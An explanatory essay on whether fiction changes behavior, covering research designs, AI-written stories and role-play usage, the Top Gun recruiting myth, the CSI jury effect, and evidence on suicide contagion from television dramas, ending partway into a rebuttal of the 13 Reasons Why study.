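# How fiction changes real behavior, and what that implies for AI storytelling

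## What would show that a story changed what people did?

Narrative persuasion is a change in a person's beliefs, attitudes, intentions or behavior that comes from following a story. The best-known claims are that a film filled navy recruiting offices, a series led teenagers to kill themselves, crime dramas made jurors harder to convince, and soap operas made families smaller. Researchers have tested some of these claims well and others hardly at all. Chatbots have begun to write stories on request for individual readers and to play the characters in them.

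Testing whether a story changed what people did is difficult mostly because people choose their stories. Someone who buys a ticket for a film about fighter pilots probably liked the armed forces already, so even if the film's audience enlists more often than other people do, the film may not be the cause. Researchers need to know the counterfactual, which is what the same people would have done without the story. Nobody can observe that, so every study uses a substitute, and its findings are about as reliable as that substitute.

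Self-selection is a bigger problem for some stories than for others. *Economic and Social Impacts of the Media* (DellaVigna and La Ferrara, 2015), a survey of evidence from outside the laboratory, points out that people mostly pick a film or a soap opera for fun. A woman who follows a soap opera is not thinking about how many children to have, so her choice of program may be unrelated to that decision. But this reasoning fails when the same taste draws people to both the story and the behavior, and the survey gives violence as an example.

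### Four kinds of evidence

Imagine a television drama about a nurse who runs a blood bank, and a claim that it made its viewers give blood.

The cheapest test is a survey that correlates viewing with behavior, but viewers may behave differently from non-viewers when the story has no effect. Suppose 300 of 1,000 adults are interested in medicine, and 20 percent of them give blood each year whatever they watch, compared with 5 percent of the other 700. If 200 of the interested adults and 100 of the others watch a medical drama, 15 percent of viewers will give blood that year, against about 7 percent of non-viewers, although the drama affected nobody. Analysts can adjust for interest in medicine, or any other difference between the groups, only if the survey asked about it. DellaVigna and La Ferrara conclude that readers should disregard correlations between violent television and violent behavior,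 even though the American Academy of Pediatrics cites them. That is severe, but such a correlation does little more than suggest what to test next.

In a randomized experiment, chance decides who watches the story. A researcher recruits 2,000 people, randomly assigns them to watch either the drama about the nurse or a different drama of the same length, and checks the blood service's records for both groups six months later. Apart from the drama they watched, the groups differ only by chance, and statistics can estimate how large a gap chance is likely to produce. The result applies to people who watched because a researcher asked them to, and who may have watched more attentively than they would at home. A field experiment avoids this problem by randomizing who encounters the story in ordinary life, for example by giving free tickets to people chosen at random. Suppose 7 percent of ticket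 holders give blood, compared with 5 percent of the others, and 40 percent of ticket holders used the ticket. The two-point gap then implies a five-point effect on those who went because of the ticket, provided the ticket itself had no other effect on donation. Experiments are close to useless for rare outcomes such as suicide, because no one could recruit enough people to detect an effect and no ethics board would approve the study.

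When a channel reaches different places at different times, the staggered arrival can sometimes substitute for a coin toss. If the channel with the nurse drama reached the northern towns in 1985 and the southern ones in 1990, an analyst can compare how donations changed in the north and south over those five years. This comparison removes the effects of permanent differences between the towns and of national trends. Staggered arrival is also the main source of evidence on effects that take years to build up. DellaVigna and La Ferrara's leading case is Globo, the Brazilian network that brought telenovelas, the country's soap operas, to one area after another. The comparison can mislead if the broadcaster went first to the towns that were already changing fastest, so analysts check the trends from before it arrived. A channel also brings news, advertising and football along with its drama,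 so the comparison measures their combined effect.

An interrupted time series needs only a start date and a long run of records. Suppose an analyst uses the trend and seasonal pattern in the blood service's last five years of monthly counts to forecast 10,000 donations for April. The drama starts on April 1 and the actual count is 11,000, so the estimated effect is 1,000 extra donations. The method can use a whole country's records, which makes it possible to detect changes in rare events. But the estimate also includes the effects of anything else unusual that happened in April, such as a train crash or an appeal for donors. Analysts can help rule these out by checking a second series that the drama should not have affected, such as donations in a neighboring country where it did not air. The forecast also becomes less reliable as time passes after the premiere.

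These designs leave large gaps. When DellaVigna and La Ferrara wrote, researchers had used the release dates of violent films to credibly estimate short-run effects on crime, but the two knew of no credible estimate of the long-run effect of violent media. For video games, even short-run effects were hard to estimate, because the amount people play varies too little from week to week.

### What the story replaces

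Time spent on a story replaces time spent on something else. DellaVigna and La Ferrara cite a figure of 2.7 hours of television a day for the average American, half of all leisure time, and they include this substitution in a small model. Let *s* be the share of time that people spend on the story, and *b* the amount of some outcome that each unit of that time produces. Let *B* be the average of *b* across everything people do, weighted by the time they spend on each activity. When the story becomes more attractive, the outcome changes in proportion to *s* × (*b* − *B*).

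In a hypothetical town, men spend 20 percent of their Saturday nights at a violent film, 30 percent in bars and 50 percent at home. The film leads to 2 assaults per 10,000 evenings, the bars to 6 and home to 1. The weighted average *B* is 2.7, which is higher than the film's 2. So a more popular violent film reduces assaults in this town, even though an evening at the film leads to twice as many assaults as an evening at home.

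Unlike a new film, an unannounced plot turn in a running series reaches people who were already watching, so it doesn't displace any other activity. In the model, its effect is just *s* times the change in *b*. A study of a surprise episode and a study of a new film can therefore reach opposite conclusions about similar content and both be correct.

### How large is large?

Studies of attitudes usually report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people's answers normally vary. The effect is the difference in average answers between people who got the story and people who did not, divided by the SD. If warmth toward blood donors has an SD of 20 points on a 100-point scale, and the drama raises the average by 4 points, the effect is 0.2 SD. The average viewer is then warmer toward donors than about 58% of the people who did not watch. Using SDs makes results on different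 scales comparable, but it does not show whether a 4-point increase in warmth matters to anyone.

Studies of births, deaths and enlistments tend to report a percentage change, but how many people that represents depends on the starting rate. A 10 percent rise from 10 deaths per 100,000 people is one more death per 100,000, while a 10 percent rise in something that half the population does is 5,000 more people per 100,000.

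The same change can look tiny in standard deviations (SD) and alarming as a percentage increase. Suppose that only the top 1 percent of people on a bell-shaped scale engage in a behavior, and that a story moves everyone up by 0.2 SD. About 1.7 percent are now past the threshold, an increase of about two thirds. This assumes that everyone moves by the same amount, which is unlikely. An average of 0.02 SD could mean that the whole audience barely moved, or that 98 people in 100 did not move at all and the other two moved by a full standard deviation. To have a good chance of detecting an average that small, an experiment needs roughly 39,000 people in each group, against about 400 for an effect of 0.2 SD. A null result from a few hundred students therefore cannot rule out a serious effect on a few vulnerable people, though it is not evidence for one either.

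### Whose behavior, and what counts as behavior

A viewer who comes to think well of blood donors has changed an attitude, one who now plans to donate has formed an intention, and one who gives blood has changed behavior. People drop out at each step, so even a well-measured effect on attitudes does not show an effect on behavior. A story can also change behavior without changing attitudes. For example, an episode that ends with the address of the nearest blood bank may bring in donors whose opinion of donation has not changed. The earlier steps are easier to measure, because a questionnaire after the credits takes only five minutes, though some participants will guess what the researcher is hoping for. Measuring behavior takes months of waiting or access to someone's records.

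A release can also reach people who never watch the work. News reports, clips and talk at school carried *13 Reasons Why*, Netflix's 2017 series about a girl's suicide, to teenagers who never saw an episode. An experiment that assigns people to watch or not measures the effect of watching, while a time series around a release date measures the effect of everything the release set off, among viewers and non-viewers alike. If the national teenage suicide rate rises by 5 percent and one teenager in ten watched, the national figures alone cannot distinguish a 50 percent rise in risk among viewers only from a 5 percent rise among all teenagers.

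### Stories that an AI writes

In the simplest kind of AI storytelling, a person types a premise and a chatbot returns a story or, with Google's Gemini Storybook, a ten-page illustrated book. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) gives the best public view of this practice. It analyzes 573,453 English-language conversations that users of free chatbots running on OpenAI's models had agreed to make public. Thirty-four percent involved a request for fiction. About half of the fiction was fan fiction, and more than a quarter was sexually explicit. Two percent of the users who requested fiction produced over 80 percent of the fiction conversations, and counting only one conversation per user lowers fiction's share to 7.1 percent. Some users asked for variations on a single story for months. The conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024, when the models were far weaker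 than today's.

A request gradually becomes co-writing when the person keeps revising and steering the story. One user in this collection reworked a time-travel romance about a news editor, Meredith Lexington, across more than 30 conversations. In *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a young user of Character.AI, a platform of chatbot characters, describes a plot that ended up three books long.

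In AI role-play, a person and a chatbot each speak or act as characters in a continuing fiction. In one of the donated chats in *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), the user plays a parent trying to assert control and the chatbot plays the rebellious child. The character often persists from one day to the next. Such role-play overlaps with the companion chatbot, which *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) defines by its persistent character and continuing relationship. *AI as Entertainment* (Kommers and Holtzman, 2026) cites an estimate that Character.AI had 20 to 28 million monthly users in August 2025. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, with its service still running, according to *An Update on Character.ai* (2026).

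Games now use AI characters too. In Enjoy-AI Town, a life simulation, a player can rise from tramp to billionaire among characters voiced by an AI. *月入300万美金的“AI版模拟人生”，抢了AI社交产品的饭碗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that the game had about 669,000 downloads and $3 million in revenue in the 30 days to November 28, 2026, and that its characters mix up their memories and repeat themselves.

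It is hard to tell how many people do any of this. OpenAI's study of ChatGPT from May 2024 to June 2025 found that 1.4 percent of conversations involved writing fiction, according to Orland's *What do people actually use ChatGPT for?* (2025). Games and role-play made up another 0.4 percent, according to De Vynck's *ChatGPT’s most searched*. But *State of AI* (2025), by Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, found that role-play accounts for more than half the use of models with downloadable weights on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hundreds of models. The two services have different users. ChatGPT is a general assistant that had more than 700 million weekly users at the time, so even a small percentage is many conversations. OpenRouter serves developers and enthusiasts, includes adult content in its role-play category, and measures use by volume of text, which gives long sessions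 more weight.

Surveys measure how many people use AI companions, not how many use AI for stories. Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026) reports that in May 2026, 35 percent of American adults had tried such an app and 8 percent called themselves frequent users. In a survey the same month by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), 27 percent of adults online had social interactions with chatbots, including general assistants such as ChatGPT. Use is much higher among teenagers. Kommers and Holtzman cite a 2025 survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in which 73 percent had used an AI companion, and a British survey in which a quarter of children aged 9 to 17 used chatbots for fun or escapism, such as games and role-play. Some of these people only talk about their day, but tens of millions have probably tried fiction with an AI, and a much smaller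 group probably does it constantly.

Much AI storytelling differs from a film in being interactive and personalized. Interactivity is the degree to which the reader's choices change the story. A printed gamebook has a little of it, since its author wrote every branch in advance, while a role-play has a great deal, since neither side knows the next scene. Personalization means fitting a story to facts about its one reader, such as their name, fears or politics. Either can occur without the other. A gamebook offers every reader the same branches, and a chatbot can write a story around someone's life that they then read from start to finish. A long role-play usually has both, so an experiment that compared it with a film could not show which property caused any difference in behavior. Separating their effects would take four groups: a fixed story, an interactive one, a personalized one, and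 one that is both.

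## Did Top Gun raise military recruiting, and did CSI change jury verdicts?

*Top Gun*, in which Tom Cruise plays a reckless Navy fighter pilot, opened in May 1986 and became a huge hit. Journalists have often repeated the false claim that it raised Navy recruiting by 500 percent. *CSI: Crime Scene Investigation*, a drama about police scientists in Las Vegas, began on CBS in October 2000 and ran for 15 seasons. There is little evidence for the claim, also often repeated by journalists, that it taught jurors to acquit guilty people, although the studies could have missed a small effect.

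### The 500 percent figure

In *Maverick Top Gun stat turns out to be a real goose*, a fact-check for the Australian news agency AAP, Summers (2022) traced the 500 percent figure to one sentence in *Operation Hollywood*, David Robb's 2004 book about the Pentagon's influence on films. Robb wrote that, according to the Navy, recruitment of young men who wanted to become naval aviators rose by that much after the film's release. He gave no reference, and Summers found no source from 1986 with the same figure.

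Later versions kept the number but changed what had supposedly risen. Several newspapers applied it to the whole Navy. FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Could 'Top Gun: Maverick' boost recruitment?* describes it as a rise in applications and attributes the figure to the Navy. FLYING's *U.S. Navy, Air Force Banking On Top Gun: Maverick Recruitment Boost* repeats a version about interest in flight training and mentions a similar claim about the Air Force, but adds that neither service has data to support them.

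The versions of the 500 percent claim that cover the whole Navy cannot be true. The Navy enlisted 87,593 people in the fiscal year before the film, so a 500 percent rise in applications would have required more than 400,000 additional applicants. All the armed services together received 628,532 applications in 1986, 0.3 percent more than in 1985, and only about 315,000 of those did not lead to enlistment.

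Robb's original claim about aviators is harder to test because Summers found no historical records of applications to become a naval aviator. Official counts of naval aviators rose from 1,343 in fiscal 1985 to 1,528 in fiscal 1989, or 14 percent, so the Navy did not take on six times as many. But the Navy decides how many pilots it trains, so applications could have jumped without changing that number.

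### How much of the 8 percent was the film?

Navy enlistment rose by 7,285 people, or 8.3 percent, to 94,878 in the fiscal year *Top Gun* came out. However, the Navy's fiscal year starts in October, so seven months of it had already passed when the film premiered on May 12.

If enlistments were spread evenly over the year, about 34,000 people would have joined between the premiere and the end of September at the 1985 rate. To account for all 7,285 extra recruits, the film would have had to raise enlistment by more than a fifth in those months. If that increase had lasted, about 106,000 people would have enlisted in the next fiscal year. About 93,000 did, 2.1 percent fewer than in 1986 but still 6 percent more than in 1985. So either the film had a strong effect that faded within months, or much of the rise had other causes. Monthly figures could help separate these explanations, but nobody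 seems to have published an analysis of them.

Many other factors could explain a rise in enlistment. *The Navy Enlistment Marketing Experiment* reports that enlistment depended on the number of recruiters and how long they had been in the job. Some kinds of advertising worked and others did not, and unemployment had a major effect. Military pay also matters. The Navy sets recruiting goals, and recruiters work harder when the goal goes up, so enlistment can rise because the Navy raised its goal.

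According to the Los Angeles Times' *'TOP GUN' BOOSTING SERVICE SIGN-UPS* (1986), calls about the Navy's aviation program doubled in Phoenix that summer, and about 90 percent of applicants there said they had seen the film. But would-be pilots were likely to see it anyway. In Los Angeles, the officer in charge of the program saw a rush of men who had already been turned down by the Navy, had dropped out of training, or were close to the age limit. Interest also grew among boys who did not yet qualify. Much of this interest could not have produced recruits that year. In San Diego, where the Navy trained its fighter pilots and much of the filming took place, the number of applicants for the officer program barely changed.

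The film also changed what recruiters did. Time reported in 1986 that theater owners in Los Angeles, Detroit and other cities had asked the Navy to set up recruiting exhibits outside their cinemas. Anyone who signed up after talking to a recruiter in front of a theater was responding to both the film and the recruiter, and the Navy did not keep track of how many did. In *['Top Gun' Boosted Recruiting and Brought the Tailhook Scandal]*

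Novelly (2022) quotes a senior recruiting officer from that year, who said recruiters were hearing fewer refusals but still had to "wear out the shoe leather." I can only guess at the overall effect, but the records are consistent with the film making many young men curious about naval aviation and raising enlistment by a few percent at most.

### The sequel, and other war films

When *Top Gun: Maverick* opened in May 2022, Navy recruiters set up booths near theater concession stands (Slayton, 2022, *Yes, the Navy is trying to recruit at 'Top Gun: Maverick' screenings*). The Air Force ran a minute-long commercial before the film and sent its own recruiters to theaters with free mugs and lanyards.

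The Navy met its recruiting goals in fiscal 2022, which ended four months after Top Gun: Maverick premiered. In fiscal 2023, the first full year after the premiere, it fell 7,464 sailors short of its active-duty enlisted goal, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General (2025). The office attributes the Navy's recruiting successes in 2022 and 2024 to incentives and a larger pool of eligible applicants.

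Concluding from this that the sequel failed would be as wrong as crediting the original with a 500 percent increase. The Columbian's *Air Force seeks recruiting lift from 'Top Gun: Maverick'* describes other conditions in 2022. Unemployment was low, the pandemic had closed the schools where recruiters usually meet young people, and private companies were offering signing bonuses. The Navy had added about $100 million to its own bonuses and relaxed its rules on tattoos and past marijuana use. With so much else changing, it would be impossible to detect an extra 2 or 3 percent from a film in annual totals.

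The Navy does not ask its sailors whether a film influenced them, according to Novelly. The Pentagon's Office of People Analytics (2026) asks people aged 16 to 21 why they might consider joining the military. In spring 2025, 53 percent chose pay and 26 percent chose adventure. A film like *Top Gun* presumably influences those who chose adventure more than those who chose pay, though people are not always good judges of their own motives.

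Economists do not seem to have published an estimate of any war film's effect on enlistment, though such a study would be feasible. A film opens across the whole country at once, so an analyst could not compare places that got it earlier with places that got it later, but could check whether enlistment rose more in counties that bought more tickets per resident. The difficulty is that people in counties where the military is popular may both buy more tickets and respond more to anything else the Navy does that summer.

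The remaining evidence is anecdotal, and not all of it supports the theory. The Navy also sent recruiters to screenings of *The Hunt for Red October*, a 1990 submarine thriller. One recruiter told the Los Angeles Times that he had talked to "about 10" people interested in signing up over two weekends (*'Red October' Inspires a Hunt for Green Navy Recruits*).

### A game made for recruiting

The US Army built *America's Army*, a free online shooting game in which people play as soldiers, to attract recruits. By 2006 it had about 7.5 million registered users.

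That year the game's developers informally surveyed recruits at Fort Benning, a training base in Georgia. About 60 percent said they had played more than five times a week, and 4 percent said they had joined specifically because of the game, according to The Christian Science Monitor. If that 4 percent held across the Army's annual quota of 80,000, the game would have brought in 3,200 soldiers. But the developers were asking about their own game, and a recruit who credited it might have enlisted anyway. The 60 percent figure is also hard to reconcile with the Army's own estimate, reported by GameSpot, that 20 to 40 percent of new recruits had played at all.

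Game Developer, relying on another article, repeats a later and bolder claim from a 2008 study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The study supposedly found that the game had more impact on recruits than all other Army advertising combined, and that it gave 30 percent of Americans aged 16 to 24 a better impression of the Army. That would be about 11 million people, well above the number of registered users two years earlier, and many of those users were surely outside that age range. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show that the game raised recruiting, because most people with a good impression of the Army never join it.

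Even a small increase in recruiting would have covered the cost of the game. It cost about $7 million to build, at a time when the Army was spending roughly $2 billion a year to recruit 120,000 soldiers, or almost $17,000 each. At that rate, the Army needed about 420 additional recruits to recover the cost, which is a third of one percent of the annual total and far too few to detect in national figures. Recruiters at a tournament in New York told CBS News that they were looking for five to ten sign-ups (*Army Recruits Video Gamers*).

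### Two opposite claims about CSI

The term "CSI effect" caught on after a Time article in late 2002. Cole and Dioso-Villa, in *Should Judges Worry About the 'CSI Effect'?*, counted 78 newspaper and magazine articles that used it in 2006 alone. They found that journalists used it for six different things, including a supposed rush of students into forensic science and the claim that CSI taught criminals how to clean up a crime scene.

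Two of the six concern how jurors decide. Many prosecutors believe that viewers of the series expect forensic evidence in every case and acquit when there is none. Some defense lawyers believe instead that the show's heroic scientists make jurors trust forensic witnesses too much, which would lead to more convictions.

Prosecutors' favorite example is Robert Blake, a television actor whom a California jury acquitted of murdering his wife. The prosecution had evidence of motive and opportunity, but Blake had tested negative for gunshot residue. The district attorney called the jurors "incredibly stupid." Laurie Levenson, a law professor, thought there was simply reasonable doubt, and we can't tell from one acquittal which of them was right.

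### What jurors expect, and what they would do

For *A Study of Juror Expectations and Demands Concerning Scientific Evidence*, Shelton, Kim and Barak surveyed 1,027 people who reported for jury duty in the summer of 2006 in Washtenaw County, Michigan, where Donald Shelton was a judge. Everyone filled in the questionnaire before the court assigned anyone to a trial.

Forty-six percent of respondents expected some kind of scientific evidence in every criminal case, 36 percent expected fingerprints and 22 percent expected DNA. Expectations depended on the crime, with 73 percent expecting DNA evidence in a rape case and only 12 percent in a theft case.

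People who watched *CSI* at least occasionally, about 42 percent of the sample, expected somewhat more of nearly every kind of evidence than the others did. The researchers scored each answer as 1 for yes, 0 for unsure and −1 for no. For scientific evidence in every criminal case, viewers averaged 0.20 and non-viewers 0.12, a gap that chance could easily produce. The widest gap in the survey was over circumstantial evidence, at 0.53 against 0.34, even though the show focuses on laboratory evidence.

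A juror may expect DNA evidence and still convict without it. So the researchers gave everyone Michigan's standard instruction on reasonable doubt and then described 13 cases, each of which lacked scientific evidence of some kind. Respondents chose from five answers, which the researchers scored from 2 for "guilty" to −2 for "not guilty." In all 13 cases, viewers leaned slightly more toward guilt than non-viewers did, the opposite of what prosecutors complain about. The differences were tiny, and only one passed the usual 5 percent test for statistical significance. It concerned a rape case with testimony but no DNA, where viewers averaged −0.06 and non-viewers −0.15. (Shelton's own summary for the government, the National Institute of Justice's *The 'CSI Effect'* (2008), has this result the wrong way round.)

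Prosecutors were right that many jurors want scientific evidence, but jurors want it whatever they watch. About 40 percent of jurors said they would acquit in a murder case that rested only on circumstantial evidence, and more than a quarter said they would acquit in a rape case that rested on the victim's testimony.

The survey has the usual weakness of comparing people who chose to watch with people who did not. Viewers were less educated on average and more often women, and the comparison of verdicts did not adjust for either. The county is also unusually well educated. Shelton's team repeated the survey in 2008 and 2009 with 1,219 people in Wayne County, which includes Detroit. This time viewers and non-viewers did not differ significantly in any of the 13 cases, according to the ABA Journal's *'CSI effect' remains a myth, retired judge says on 20th anniversary*.

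### Shelton's alternative: a "tech effect"

If the series did not raise jurors' expectations, a general "tech effect" might have, as Shelton and his colleagues suggest. Jurors carry computers in their pockets and read about people freed from prison by DNA tests, so they reasonably assume that the police have good technology too. In Wayne County, people who used more gadgets expected more scientific evidence.

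This is plausible, but the support for it is no stronger than the evidence Shelton rejects from prosecutors. People who own many gadgets differ from other people in income, age and much else. The two explanations are also hard to separate, since Shelton accepts that crime dramas are one of the many sources from which jurors learn about science. Non-viewers may also pick up expectations from talk and news about the series, which a comparison of viewers and non-viewers would miss.

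Cole and Dioso-Villa point out that forensic science has improved enormously in a century, so jurors' expectations ought to have risen too. Only an increase beyond what the real technology justifies would be a problem for the courts.

### Mock juries

Most experiments with mock jurors have not found that viewers acquit more often. Cole and Dioso-Villa describe two by Kimberlianne Podlas. In the first, 306 college students judged a rape case that depended on whether there was consent, so forensic evidence would not have helped. In the second, 538 people deliberated in small groups about two crimes. In both experiments, frequent viewers were no more likely to acquit for lack of forensic evidence.

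*The CSI Effect and the impact of DNA evidence on mock jurors* reports a more mixed result. In the study, 178 students read about a burglary in which DNA evidence pointed to the defendant, pointed away, or was absent. Without incriminating DNA, heavy viewers rated the defendant as less guilty than other students did, but their verdicts did not differ. The students hardly mentioned the series when they deliberated.

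The evidence is also weak for the claim that viewers trust forensic evidence too much. In the same experiment, viewing made no difference to judgments of guilt when the DNA was incriminating. N. J. Schweitzer and Michael Saks gave 48 students a trial transcript in which an expert overstated what a hair from the crime scene could prove. Viewers were more critical of the expert's evidence than non-viewers, though they also thought they understood forensic science better. In a study of 140 students, viewers were likewise more alert to flaws in a forensic test. However, Cole and Dioso-Villa mention one series of studies by Steven Smith whose results suggest that viewers do trust forensic evidence too much.

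In these experiments, the researchers randomly assigned the evidence participants read about, but participants had chosen for themselves what to watch on television. A better test would randomly assign people to watch months of forensic drama or something else, and would need far more than 48 participants.

Eatley, Hueston and Price combined earlier studies in a meta-analysis and concluded that the series has had an appreciable effect on the justice system by changing which evidence jurors expect. That agrees with the small differences in expectations in Washtenaw County, but it does not show that verdicts changed, and combining studies does not remove the self-selection in each of them. In more recent work, Meeks, Hammonds and Davis found that participants who considered the dramas realistic were more confident in their verdicts, especially if they were studying criminal justice.

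### Acquittal rates

If *CSI* made jurors more likely to acquit, acquittals should have become more common after the show began in October 2000. Cole and Dioso-Villa collected jury verdicts from the federal courts and from eight states, including California, Texas, Florida and New York, for various years between 1986 and 2008. They found no significant change when they treated each jurisdiction's annual rate as one observation. When they treated each trial as one observation, acquittals were significantly more common after 2001 and after 2002 than before the series, but the rate had been climbing since 1997. The federal acquittal rate fell. Acquittal rates varied far more between jurisdictions than over time.

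These data would miss some effects. Prosecutors may have dropped weak cases or found ways to explain missing evidence to jurors. The figures also include only trials that ended in a verdict, which leaves out hung juries. A lone juror who insists on DNA evidence is more likely to hang the jury than to persuade eleven others to acquit.

Still, a large effect would be hard to miss. If 42 percent of potential jurors watch CSI, as in Washtenaw County, only about one in 750 randomly chosen juries of twelve would have no viewers. If the series made its viewers refuse to convict, it would have disrupted almost every trial without forensic evidence.

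### Acting on a believed effect

The Navy and the courts both changed their practices because of effects that nobody had measured. This cost the military little, since the producers of *Top Gun* paid $1.8 million for the use of ships, aircraft and a base. The Navy also got changes to the script. The hero's partner originally died in a midair collision, but the Navy complained that too many pilots were crashing, so the filmmakers had him die while ejecting from a spinning jet. *Time* reported that by late 1986 the Pentagon was reviewing more than 200 screenplays.

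Because people believed the film influenced behavior, they could also blame it for misconduct. At the 1991 convention of the Tailhook Association, a group for naval aviators, Navy and Marine officers allegedly assaulted 83 women and seven men. Novelly reports that some senior officers told investigators the film's image of pilots had influenced the younger men. That may be partly true, but it was also a convenient explanation for their commanders. Cole and Dioso-Villa suspect something similar of prosecutors, who can blame an acquittal on television instead of on a weak case.

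The belief that *CSI* sways juries changed how lawyers try cases. In a published study, the prosecutor's office in Maricopa County, Arizona, warned that *CSI* had a significant influence on justice, but conceded that verdicts had not noticeably shifted from guilty to not guilty. The office found that prosecutors were taking more steps to head off jurors' expectations.

Many of those steps come during jury selection, when lawyers question potential jurors and can reject some of them. In a Mississippi case, the district attorney asked who watched *CSI*, told the panel it was make-believe, and asked them not to speculate about missing DNA or fingerprints. The state's supreme court allowed it. Cole and Dioso-Villa think judges should stop lawyers from making such statements, because the statements may create a bias. Shelton agrees that such talk affects jurors, who may think about the series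 only because a lawyer brought it up.

Prosecutors also present more "negative evidence," which is testimony about why there is no forensic evidence. A technician might explain that the police dusted for fingerprints and found none. Such testimony can have a much larger effect than any researchers have found for *CSI*. In an experiment with simulated cases about date-rape drugs, Gwen Jenkins and Regina Schuller found that it canceled out the effect of a negative drug test, even though a negative test is some evidence that no drug was used.

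Some judges now address *CSI*'s possible influence in their jury instructions. Ohio's standard instructions mention the show by name. In Maryland, a judge told the jury in Emmanuel Robinson's burglary-conspiracy trial that the law did not require the state to use any particular investigative technique or scientific test. The jury convicted him. The state's highest court reversed the conviction in 2014. It reasoned that research had not established that a *CSI* effect exists, and that the defense lawyer had only pointed out that the police found none of Robinson's fingerprints or DNA.

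## Do dramatized suicides lead to real ones?

Some dramatized suicides probably do lead to real ones, for a few weeks after they appear. The best evidence concerns teenage girls who went to an emergency room after harming themselves, nearly all of whom survived. Researchers still disagree about whether any drama has raised the number of deaths.

Suicide contagion is a rise in suicidal behavior caused by learning about or watching a suicide, real or fictional. It is also called the Werther effect, after Goethe's *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774), a novel about a young man who kills himself after the woman he loves rejects him. According to Romer (2020), in *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide*, people said that young men were following Werther's example, and some countries banned the book.

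The evidence for those deaths is weak. It consists of stories about individual readers, with no count of suicides before and after the book came out. The bans show only that officials feared imitation. Even a copy found beside a body would prove little, because the novel was so popular that many young men owned one. Deaths that families have linked to chatbots raise the same problem, because many people use chatbots.

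According to Romer, researchers look instead for a rise in suicidal behavior just after the story appears, among people who resemble the character, and preferably by the same method.

### Soap operas and television films

The sociologist David Phillips, who coined the term "Werther effect" in 1974, later studied suicide stories in American soap operas. He reported that real suicides and fatal single-vehicle crashes rose after these stories aired in 1977. But he had taken the broadcast dates from newspaper summaries, and eight of the 13 were wrong, which made his before-and-after comparisons for those broadcasts worthless. Kessler and Stipp then examined 15 soap opera stories from the same year and found no increase in suicides in the four days starting with each broadcast (reported in Niederkrotenthaler, Kirchner and colleagues, 2021, *Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes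 following fictional portrayals of suicide*). Only two of the 15 stories involved a death, so this was a weak test of whether fictional suicides lead to real ones.

The German series *Tod eines Schülers* ("Death of a Student") was a better test, because it ran in 1981 and again in 1982. The student dies in the first of its six episodes, and the other five explore why. Schmidtke and Häfner used records from 1976 to 1984 to count real suicides by the student's method over about 70 days from each broadcast, and found an increase. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues rate this study and three other older studies of deaths as at serious risk of bias, mainly because the studies did not adjust for long-term trends or other possible causes. Only the German study found an association.

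*The impact of suicide in television movies* (Gould and Shaffer, 1986) tracked suicides and suicide attempts among teenagers in the New York area around the broadcasts of four films in the fall and winter of 1984–85. Attempts averaged 14 in the two weeks before a film and 22 in the two weeks after. Deaths were also higher than predicted after three of the four films. However, two of the films aired so close together that the weeks after one overlapped with the weeks before the next. The before-and-after comparison also does not account for seasonal changes in suicidal behavior. *Fictional depiction of suicide in television films and imitation effects* (Berman, 1988) used U.S. national data on three films, two of which Gould and Shaffer had studied, and found no increase in suicides.

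### An episode of Casualty

Most of these researchers worked from old records and could not tell who had watched. But Hawton, Simkin and colleagues, who wrote *Effects of a drug overdose in a television drama* (1999), learned in advance that an episode of *Casualty*, a popular British hospital drama, would show a pilot in his thirties who had seriously harmed himself. They arranged for 49 hospitals to count patients who had deliberately harmed themselves in the same general way during the three weeks before and the three weeks after the broadcast on November 2, 1996.

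Before the episode, the hospitals saw about 709 such patients a week. The number was 17 percent higher in the first week after it (95 percent interval: 7 to 28 percent) and 9 percent higher in the second, and returned to normal in the third. The two increases amount to roughly 185 extra patients. Deaths did not rise, though there were too few for a reliable comparison.

Clinicians also asked about half of the patients at 25 hospitals what they had watched. In the first week, 32 of those interviewed had seen the episode, and about six of them said it had influenced their decision. Before the broadcast, 16 percent of patients had watched the previous week's *Casualty*. If watching the episode had caused the whole 17 percent increase, viewers should have made up about 28 percent of patients in the week after it, but they made up 18 percent. So most of the extra patients probably had not seen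 the episode. Some may have heard about it from others, but part of the increase may have been unrelated to *Casualty*, because a three-week baseline is too short to reveal seasonal patterns.

The episode had a clearer effect on how viewers harmed themselves. Twice as many viewers as before used the method it showed, while non-viewers' choice of method hardly changed.

### 13 Reasons Why and the 195 deaths

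Netflix released all 13 episodes of the first season of *13 Reasons Why* on March 31, 2017. The series is about Hannah Baker, a 17-year-old who dies by suicide and leaves tapes for the people she blames. Suicide prevention groups objected that it showed her death in detail, made seeking help look futile, and presented suicide as a way to affect other people. Its creators thought that showing how painful the death was would deter viewers from suicide.

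*Association Between the Release of Netflix's 13 Reasons Why and Suicide Rates* (Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues, 2020) analyzed American death records from 2013 to 2017. In April 2017, the suicide rate among 10- to 17-year-olds was 29 percent higher than expected from the trend and the season (95 percent interval: 9 to 53 percent). Using a second model, the researchers estimated 195 extra suicides in this age group between April and December. Adult suicides did not rise significantly, nor did homicides, which the researchers used to check for wider social changes.

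The 195 deaths include both boys and girls. The April increase was 35 percent for boys and 15 percent for girls, and only the boys' increase was statistically significant. The researchers described the association as restricted to boys, but the data don't establish that. The confidence interval for girls ran from an 11 percent fall to a 50 percent rise, so girls may have been affected just as much.

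The researchers' 95 percent interval for the 195 extra deaths, 168 to 222, is also much too narrow. The 195 is the difference between about 1,346 recorded deaths and a forecast of about 1,151, but the interval is what one gets by treating the 195 as a direct count of deaths. Accounting for chance variation in the recorded deaths alone would widen it to roughly 123 to 267, and error in the forecast could widen it further.

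The timing suggests that the forecast was too low. Only 58 of the 195 deaths fell in April, and the rest came between May and December. Public interest in the series had nearly vanished by the end of June, so the series probably doesn't explain extra deaths in December.

### Romer's objection and the reply

Romer argues that the model did not account for a steep rise already under way. Suicide rates among 15- to 19-year-olds had been climbing since 2008, and the rate for young men jumped by 20 percent from 2016 to 2017, more than a single series is likely to cause. He also thinks a story about a girl's suicide should affect girls more than boys.

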